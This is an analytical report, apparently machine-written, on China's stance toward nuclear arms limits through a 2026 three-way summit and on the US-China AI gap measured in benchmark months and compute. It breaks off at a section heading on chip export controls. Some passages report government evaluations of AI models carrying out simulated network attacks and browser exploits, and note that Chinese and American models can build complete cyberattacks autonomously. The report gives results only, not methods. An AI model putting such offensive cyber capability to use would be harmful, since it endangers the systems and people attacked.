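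### Numbers, secrecy and distrust

Analysts who accept that numbers matter often disagree about which weapons to count. Fiona Cunningham, an American political scientist, suggests a "combine principle", which the South China Morning Post describes as discussing non-nuclear strategic weapons alongside nuclear ones. The non-nuclear category includes missile defences, precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks on military infrastructure. This approach could address China's fear that American non-nuclear weapons might disarm it, but it would make any agreement much harder to write because there is no obvious way to compare a cyberattack with a warhead.

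According to the South China Morning Post's *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*, Sha Zukang, a retired diplomat who was China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva in the 1990s, expected China to enter a three-way arms control agreement with Washington and Moscow eventually, calling this "a matter of time". In line with China's official condition, he said this depended on the United States' progress in reducing its arsenal. In the same speech, however, he argued for fewer restrictions on China in the meantime, urging it to review its no-first-use pledge in response to the growing American military presence in the region.

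Secrecy was probably a weaker obstacle in 2020 than earlier, because China's forces were more mobile. Zhao thought Beijing could therefore reveal more about the size of its arsenal and its plans. He still advised Washington to concentrate at first on limits that satellites and other national means could check, and not to press for intrusive inspections. China did accept inspections under the test ban, but inspectors looking for signs of an explosion would learn much less about how to destroy Chinese forces than inspectors counting missiles at their bases.

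Chinese distrust of arms control itself began well before the Trump administration. An earlier Chinese government text, reproduced by the Nautilus Institute, opposes using arms control as "a tool to weaken other countries" and reinforce military superiority. Zhao found that scepticism about negotiating was wider and deeper among Chinese experts than among American ones, and he attributed part of it to inexperience. The United States and Russia had spent decades learning how to inspect each other's forces while protecting their own secrets. He argued that China, which had no such experience, undervalued what agreements could achieve. He considered this a more fundamental problem than any specific security concern, and proposed inviting Chinese officials to watch the mock inspections used to train American inspectors.

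If Zhao is right, a smaller gap would not be enough to bring China into the talks. Chinese officials would also need experience with modest agreements before they trusted a large one, and they had little chance to gain that experience while China stayed out.

### The case questions

| Question | Offer of 1982 | Test ban of 1996 | Three-way talks, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | A few hundred warheads at most; the superpowers had about 50,000 | 45 tests; the United States had 1,050 | About 300 warheads; the United States and Russia had about 6,000 each |
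| What would the limit have fixed in place? | A gap of thousands of warheads, once the superpowers had halved their arsenals | The American lead in warhead design | Unclear; a freeze would have kept the gap, an equal ceiling would have let China grow |
| Who wrote it? | China | A multilateral conference that included China | The United States proposed the talks |
| How would the parties have checked it? | International verification, with no details | A network of sensors and on-site inspections | Never settled |
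| What did the other side offer China? | Nothing; the superpowers did not take up the plan | An end to their own tests | No known concession |
| What did China do? | Made the offer, then dropped the figure | Finished testing, then signed | Refused unless the United States came down to its level |

The test ban, which China signed, was the only limit discussed here that China had helped negotiate and that bound the other nuclear powers in the same way. This fits the distrust explanation. It was also the only limit that left China free to enlarge its arsenal. As in 1963, China's unfinished work may explain its decisions better than the size of the gap between arsenals does. China had finished testing in 1996, but in 2020 it was still building its arsenal, and Fu's condition left it free to continue as long as the American arsenal remained much larger.

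## Nuclear talks with a larger Chinese arsenal, 2023–2026

In 2020 Fu Cong said that China would join nuclear talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. China has since narrowed the gap by building more warheads. If the gap kept China out of the talks, China should have been more willing to negotiate in 2026 than in 2020.

### How much of the gap has closed

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 600. The United States and Russia each have at least 5,000, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's in 2020 and is now about eight times as large.

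Other ways of counting give very different gaps. The American and Russian warhead figures below are Federation of American Scientists estimates, reported in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). The Chinese figures and the launcher comparison come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

| Measure | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
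| All warheads, including retired ones | about 620 | about 5,000 | about 5,400 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 620 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | perhaps 34 | about 1,800 | about 1,800 |
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | the most of the three | fewer than China | fewer than China |

China leads in launchers because it has built hundreds of missile silos in its northern deserts. It still stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so it is furthest behind in weapons ready for immediate use.

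Most of the growth in China's arsenal came before 2025. The Pentagon put the arsenal in the low 200s in 2020, when independent estimates were nearer 300. The Pentagon's estimate had passed 500 by May 2023 (South China Morning Post, *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*) and 600 by mid-2024 (Kuramitsu 2025, *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*). In its newest report, from December 2025, the Pentagon left the total in the low 600s and noted "a slower rate of production" (The Philadelphia Inquirer 2025). SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025.

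The Pentagon did not explain the slowdown, and it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number from 620, China would have to add between 75 and 95 a year, about four times as many as it added in 2025. SIPRI calculates that even then China would have only about a quarter as many warheads as the United States or Russia has in its stockpile today.

Some American officials expect China to catch up much sooner. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). His estimate is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's projection, unless he was counting launchers instead of warheads.

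Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that leaders since the 1960s have sized the force according to which country they saw as the main adversary, which was the Soviet Union in the 1980s and is the United States now. China may therefore not be aiming for parity. If Zhang is right, its leaders would be ready to negotiate only once they believed that enough of their weapons could survive an American attack, whatever the ratio of warheads.

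That belief may be weakening even as the arsenal grows. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies (summarised in La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, 2026). Some Chinese military researchers doubt that China's missiles would survive an American strike guided by AI, and the Times suggested that this fear could make China less open to limits. The studies are not official policy, and they do not show that AI can already find China's mobile or hidden missiles. But they suggest that China could close much of the warhead gap and still feel too vulnerable to accept a cap.

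### The 2023 meeting and the 2024 suspension

American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what China called "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation. By then China had more than 500 warheads. The Americans asked China to be more open about its arsenal and to work on reducing the risk of war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Neither request would have capped China's forces. The meeting reportedly made little progress.

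China suspended the talks in July 2024 and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This is some of the clearest evidence in the nuclear record that China links arms control to other disputes, because its stated reason had nothing to do with the size of its arsenal or with inspections. Gerald Brown, a former State Department intelligence analyst, told CNN that China has long used nuclear talks as a "tool to gain political concessions" on Taiwan (CNN report, carried in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

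Taiwan may also have been a convenient excuse for Chinese officials to stop, since the United States had asked for the kind of openness that China usually resists. Either way, China lost little by suspending the talks. Cancelling talks works as a punishment only when the other side wants them more, and Washington had been asking for these talks for years.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China accepted that nuclear risks needed reducing, but its main proposal was again that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty pledge no first use. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics call such a pledge unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. The proposal would change nothing for China, which has already made the pledge.

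China's arsenal had at least doubled since 2020, but the government's formal condition for joining negotiations on limits was still that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in more than half a century. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026).

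China's build-up was part of the American case for letting the treaty lapse. Some US politicians argued that an extension would make it harder to respond to China, GDN Online reported. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Shen Jian, the Chinese ambassador, replied that China would not join new negotiations at this stage, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026).

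In May, Xi and Putin jointly criticised Washington for letting the treaty expire. They also said Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence system threatened global strategic stability.

In 2021 the United States extended New START without China. Five years later China had about twice as many warheads, and its absence had become a reason for the United States to reject limits on itself. That rejection makes it harder to meet China's condition that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years, and supporters of an American increase justify it by pointing to China's new weapons.

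### The alleged nuclear test of 2020

At the same conference in February, DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. Later that month, Yeaw said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at Lop Nur, which he called "a probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. American officials later put its force at the equivalent of 10 tons of conventional explosive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

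China denies carrying out the test. Shen called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. Trump had said in 2025 that the United States would do so "on an equal basis" with Russia and China.

The dispute affects how much weight to put on China's signing of the test ban in 1996, the strongest case of China accepting a limit while far behind. If the accusation is true, China broke that limit and had not finished the testing it wanted to do. The public evidence is too limited to settle whether it is true. Yeaw himself argues that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size, so outsiders may be unable to confirm the charge or the denial.

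Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. If so, that supports the secrecy explanation. Such stations would reveal very little about where China keeps its missiles, so China's secrecy seems to extend beyond protecting its deterrent.

American and Chinese officials discussed the allegation quietly during 2026, mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. In October CNN reported that Chinese officials had suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, and that the United States was also open to visits to test sites. China normally resists inspection, so such an offer would have been striking. But on 9 October senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. Former American officials told CNN they suspected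 that China might have suggested the visits only to create goodwill before a summit.

In May, France, Britain and the United States made a more modest proposal that the five powers discuss better ways of detecting small tests. The prospects for those discussions worsened on 8 October, when Yeaw repeated the charge against China at a public event in New York. Several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational".

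China kept meeting American officials on the subject for months after the first public accusation, although it had broken off nuclear talks in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A hostile American act therefore does not always end talks.

### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In the weeks before the Shenzhen summit, Chinese officials gave two different conditions for nuclear talks. When Trump raised three-way negotiations with Xi in September, Xi pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals, a US official told CNN. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said talks were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). The next day the Foreign Ministry said the United States must first meet its special responsibility for nuclear disarmament,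 according to CRI's *외교부 "미국은 핵 군축에 관한 특별 우선 책임 우선 이행해야"* (2026).

The Foreign Ministry's condition fits the inferiority explanation, and the embassy's fits linkage. China can use whichever condition suits the occasion, so meeting one would not necessarily lead it to negotiate.

Xi, Trump and Putin met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. In the first of the nuclear point's two sentences, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used these words in 1985, and China endorsed them in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022).

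In their declaration, the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They agreed to no limits on their arsenals, no timetable and no way to check compliance. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi had also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. Neither proposal appears in the declaration.

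China has agreed to discuss nuclear risks in a dedicated group with the United States and Russia, after years of refusing three-way arms control negotiations. A Responsible Statecraft analysis, summarised in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين*, describes this as important but notes that China had already discussed these risks among the five recognised nuclear powers. Only the three-way format is new, and China has not committed to discussing limits.

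### Xi's omission and Trump's 2,000 weapons

Two details from the day of the summit could mean that China's position on limits is softening. First, in remarks that the state news agency Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that he did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it engages in arms control.

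The omission is weak evidence that China had dropped the demand. Xi was hosting the two presidents it is aimed at, and he wanted the summit to succeed. He had made much the same argument in private in September, and his Foreign Ministry had repeated it in public five weeks before the summit. If China had dropped the demand, its diplomats would have had good reason to say so, because Washington had wanted to hear it since 2019.

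Trump told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He described the Chinese reply as "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" and called that "a hard thing for me to do".

If Trump's account is accurate, China has set a numerical condition for the first time since it dropped its 50 percent condition of 1982. The new condition would be much easier to meet than Fu's demand of 2020. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads in total, nearly five times China's 620. If the cut came entirely from the stockpile, about 1,700 usable warheads would remain, well over twice China's total. China would be offering to stop while it was far behind, as Huang Hua had offered in 1982, which would count against the inferiority explanation.

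There are good reasons not to rely on this figure. Trump is its only source, and he did not say which Chinese official had mentioned it, when, or whether Russia would have to make the same cut. He may have been paraphrasing a general demand for large reductions, or imagining what China would say. Even if a Chinese official used the number, it may have been a way of declining, like Fu's invitation to come down to China's level. The account would be more credible if a Chinese official repeated the figure in public or an American negotiator confirmed it.

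Nothing in the following two weeks settled the question. At a press conference the day after the summit, Trump warned that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was dangerous for the three powers not to talk, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). The Arms Control Association gave no date or agenda for the dialogue in its December account. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

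China has therefore become somewhat more willing to talk about nuclear risks. The only sign that it has become more willing to limit its arsenal is a remark by Trump that nobody else has confirmed.

### The case questions

| Question | Consultations, 2023–2024 | Talks on testing, 2026 | Shenzhen dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did China stand? | Over 500 warheads and growing fast | 45 declared tests; the United States had 1,050 | About 620 warheads and growing more slowly |
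| What would the limit have fixed in place? | Nothing; the United States asked for openness and risk reduction | Nothing new; better checks on the existing test ban | Nothing; the leaders agreed only to talk |
| Who wrote it? | The United States made the main requests | France, Britain and the United States proposed better monitoring | All three governments, at a summit in China |
| How would the parties have checked it? | No known plan | Better detection, perhaps with site visits | No checks |
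| What did the other side offer China? | No known concession | Perhaps access to American sites in return | No known concession tied to the dialogue |
| What did China do? | Met once, then suspended the talks over Taiwan | Denied the test, kept meeting, denied proposing visits | Agreed to a dialogue without a date |

China's willingness to talk has not followed the growth of its arsenal. The arsenal grew faster than ever between 2020 and 2024, yet China attended one meeting and then suspended talks with the United States. By 2026 it had promised a dialogue, although its arsenal had hardly grown since 2024.

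Relations with Washington changed much more in those two years. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Trump had held off on tightening restrictions on advanced chips, and on the day of the summit, according to Xinhua, he told Xi that the United States "does not support Taiwan independence". This pattern fits the linkage explanation better than the inferiority explanation, although two changes of course are limited evidence. The end of New START may also have given China a reason to talk, since the American arsenal could now grow.

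A weaker form of the inferiority explanation is still plausible. The American arsenal is still eight times the size of China's, and Chinese leaders may be waiting for something closer to equality. But the explanation has become hard to test, because China has never said how small the gap would have to be.

The new dialogue could provide better tests, such as whether China accepts a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, similar to its existing agreement with Russia. China voluntarily told the United States in advance about long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has rejected calls to join new agreements of this kind. Continued refusal would suggest distrust, or a wish to keep something to bargain with. In unofficial talks in Beijing in November, a delegation led by NTI and including former senior US officials discussed another modest subject, how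 to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use (NTI, 2026).

An equal ceiling on launchers would be a more demanding test of whether China rejects limits because its arsenal is smaller. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. A voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below 700 would therefore restrict China little and leave it free to build more warheads. The promise would need no inspectors at first, although it could become unstable without them. If China refused even that, its smaller arsenal would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

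## How close China is to the United States in AI

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, a gap China can point to when it declines nuclear limits. AI capability has no unit as simple as a warhead, so analysts usually measure the gap in months. They take a Chinese model, find the earliest American model that did as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases. Most estimates from 2026 put China four to nine months behind. China is further behind in producing AI chips than it is in warheads.

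The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a method that puts the model 3.4 months behind, because it matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that much earlier. But by June the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. The lag measures how long ago American developers passed China's present level. China may need more or less time than that to reach the present American level.

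### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters private. The gap roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI scored about 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro about 159. The margins of error overlapped, so the four-month figure is approximate.

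McGuire's estimate of eight months matches a US government evaluation. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

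p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between them into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values that best fitted the results of 35 models and gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

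CAISI's estimate of the gap is twice Epoch AI's partly because the two used different tests. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI calculated that the model would be only two months behind if judged by the tests DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

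Developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that outside companies hosting Chinese models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, and it reproduced one of the developer's published scores as a check.

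CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. CAISI's next result, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), did not show a wider gap either. It found the Chinese model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

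The gap also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and nearly seven months behind at carrying out a long attack on a simulated company network. The institute cautioned that these results cannot be extended to other capabilities.

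### Parity in July and a wider gap in autumn

The strongest claims of parity followed Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead no longer held.

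A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best American models did about 20 times. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

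Most results from the autumn suggest a gap of at least six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning in September. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the lag in its title for Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the leading American model now scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model 47, and puts the lag at up to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so part of the gap in scores may be due to that change.

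China looks closer when measured by test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the newest DeepSeek model scored 3 percent below the leading American model on a set of tests called LiveBench, a gap that was 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The DeepSeek model ranked sixth. A percentage gap in scores is not comparable with a lag in months, however, because a few points can represent several months of progress when many models score about the same.

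The other finding comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. Both can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Sharing this ability does not make them equally strong, since Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous.

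| Date | Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, open-weight against closed | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, open-weight against closed | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
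| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning, open-weight against closed | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Press estimate for Chinese models generally | up to 9 months |

"Rough parity" therefore overstates China's position, although China is clearly a near-peer. The gap may also have narrowed until the summer and then widened, but the figures come from different tests, and a single strong release can change the ranking for a few weeks.

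### What unreleased models hide

All these estimates of the lag are based on models that developers let others test. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch AI's warning that American companies keep their most advanced systems out of the comparison. The real gap is therefore probably longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months, though Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would partly offset this.

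Mythos Preview gives some idea of how large a lead can be missed by comparing only publicly available models. Anthropic restricted it to trusted organisations that defend software against attack, but let CAISI test it. It scored 57 percent on the browser test, against 41 for the best American model on general sale and 21 for GLM-5.2. On the unpublished software test, it scored 80 percent and the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 78. Most of its lead over public models was therefore in the one dangerous skill measured by the browser test.

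Unreleased models would complicate any limit tied to current capability. If both countries agreed to train nothing better than the best existing model, they would first have to establish which model that was, and American companies might have to reveal systems they had never released. If the agreement counted only public models, a company with a stronger private one would have to shelve it or break the agreement.

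### The gap in computing power

McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, which implies a gap of 50 to 1. He gives no calculation for the estimate, and it covers only what China produces. Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

A comparison of individual chips also shows China well behind, though it doesn't measure national totals. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion when running a model. Matching the raw speed of one Nvidia chip would therefore take 25 of Huawei's. The gap in memory is smaller, as the Huawei chip has half as much as Nvidia's.

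Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, roughly eleven times as many as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

China's large electricity supply does not make up for its shortage of chips. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power helps it run less efficient chips, but she argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds it back.

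### Why the models are closer than the chips

China has stayed close partly because repeating an achievement takes less compute than reaching it first. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 almost six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, with about an eleventh of the training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored only 126 with more than three times the training compute of Kimi K2.5, because methods improved greatly between the two. A follower with fewer chips can stay only a few months behind if it adopts better methods quickly.

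Chinese developers may also be learning directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

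The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 did well in general rankings but badly at cyberattacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many cyber requests, so there are fewer of these answers to copy. If this explanation is right, distillation would keep China close behind the United States in the skills that American companies sell openly, but would not by itself put China ahead.

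Chinese companies also use more computing power than Chinese-made chips supply. McGuire says they use US chips that they buy legally, smuggle through other countries or rent in foreign data centres. The United States tightened its rules on rented chips in the autumn, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result. American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation. If Chinese models keep falling further behind, that would suggest China had stayed close by relying heavily on American technology.

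Even if the two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips would be ahead in AI because it could run more copies of its model, serve more customers and try more experiments. Qian writes that compute shortages already leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to test new ideas.

### A worked comparison of limits

This comparison uses illustrative numbers to show how the same kinds of limit affect two rivals when the gap between them is in warheads, model capability or computing power.

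Suppose the leader has 5,000 warheads and the follower has 600, close to the American and Chinese totals. A freeze would keep the ratio at about 8 to 1, and so would cutting both arsenals in half. But under a common ceiling of 1,500, the leader would have to scrap 3,500 warheads, or 70 percent of its arsenal, while the follower could expand to two and a half times its present size.

For AI, suppose that capability means the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose also that this length doubles every four months, the rate McGuire gives for AI capability generally. If the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

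2^(L/4)

An eight-month lag is two doublings in the length of tasks that models can complete, so the leader's best model can complete tasks four times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's can complete eight-hour tasks, the follower's can complete two-hour tasks.

A freeze keeps the leader at eight hours and the follower at two. A ceiling of eight hours lets the follower reach four hours after four months and catch up with the leader after eight months, if it keeps up its pace. The leader would keep its current capability but lose its whole lead. Without any limit, the leader would reach 32 hours after eight months and the follower eight hours.

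If the lag is only four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2, with the leader at eight hours and the follower at four. A freeze preserves that smaller advantage, while a ceiling at eight hours lets the follower catch up in four months. The difference between a freeze and an equal ceiling shrinks with the lag and disappears when the two sides are level.

Computing power looks more like warheads. Suppose McGuire's production figure also holds for each side's total computing power, so that the leader has 100 units and the follower has 2. Freezing both totals or cutting both in half would keep the ratio at 50 to 1.

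| Limit | Warheads | AI, eight-month lag | AI, four-month lag | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 and 600 | 8-hour and 2-hour tasks | 8-hour and 4-hour tasks | 100 and 2 |
| Freeze | About 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Both halve | 2,500 and 300; about 8 to 1 | No practical equivalent | No practical equivalent | 50 and 1; 50 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling | At 1,500, the leader scraps 70 percent | At 8 hours, level after eight months | At 8 hours, level after four months | At 100, the follower may grow fiftyfold |

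If AI capability were capped at the present American level, China could reach the cap in months. It would take much longer to reach a cap on warheads or computing power. China would need about ten to twelve years to go from 600 warheads to 1,500 at the rate the Pentagon's projection implies, and 45 years at its 2025 rate. Its computing power would take more than five years to grow fiftyfold, even if it doubled every year.

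A lower ceiling on computing power would help the follower more. With a ceiling of 10 units, the leader would have to shut down 90 percent of its capacity, while the follower could grow fivefold. The United States would have little reason to accept such a limit.

A cap on the size of a single training run would restrict China less than a cap on total national compute, because a country short of chips can still concentrate them on one large run. If the cap were set at the size of GPT-5's run, Moonshot AI could use eleven times as much compute as it did for Kimi K2.5, provided it could get the chips.

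Such a cap would not freeze the two sides' capabilities, because methods would keep improving. It might also miss much of the training if it covered only the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7 percent by late 2026. The share of later training is projected to rise from 5 to 55 percent. Under such a cap, the country with more chips could keep improving its models in the later stages.

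### Which limits a close follower should prefer

A close follower should prefer an equal ceiling on capability, set at or above the leader's present level. It can keep improving while the leader waits, and it can catch up without as many chips as the leader. The main exception is a follower that expects to overtake the leader soon, because the ceiling would keep it from pulling ahead. The results from autumn 2026 give China little reason to expect that, though Chinese leaders may know of unreleased models or chips that outsiders do not.

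A freeze on capability hurts a follower that is catching up, because the follower loses the gains it expected, and helps one that is falling behind, because the gap would otherwise grow. If both sides keep improving at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 4 with or without a freeze. China therefore had more reason to accept a freeze in the autumn, when most results showed it six months or more behind, than in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up.

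China would probably resist a freeze on computing power for the same reason it gives for resisting limits on warheads, which is that it is far behind the United States. The gap in computing power, at 50 to 1, is wider than the 8 to 1 gap in warheads. Setting the same high ceiling for both countries would be fairer on paper, but worth little to China unless it could also get the chips. A rule of conduct, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, would not change any of these ratios.

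If AI were capped at the present American level, the United States would lose its lead within months, so Washington has little reason to offer the limit that China should want most. Such an offer would be a good test of the inferiority explanation, which predicts that China would accept.

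## US chip export controls and China's response

The United States imposed its AI chip export controls alone, and they hold back only China, so China could not choose whether to accept them as it could with nuclear limits. The controls still affect whether China will agree to limits on AI, because they give China both a reason to distrust American proposals and something to ask for in return.

### How the controls work

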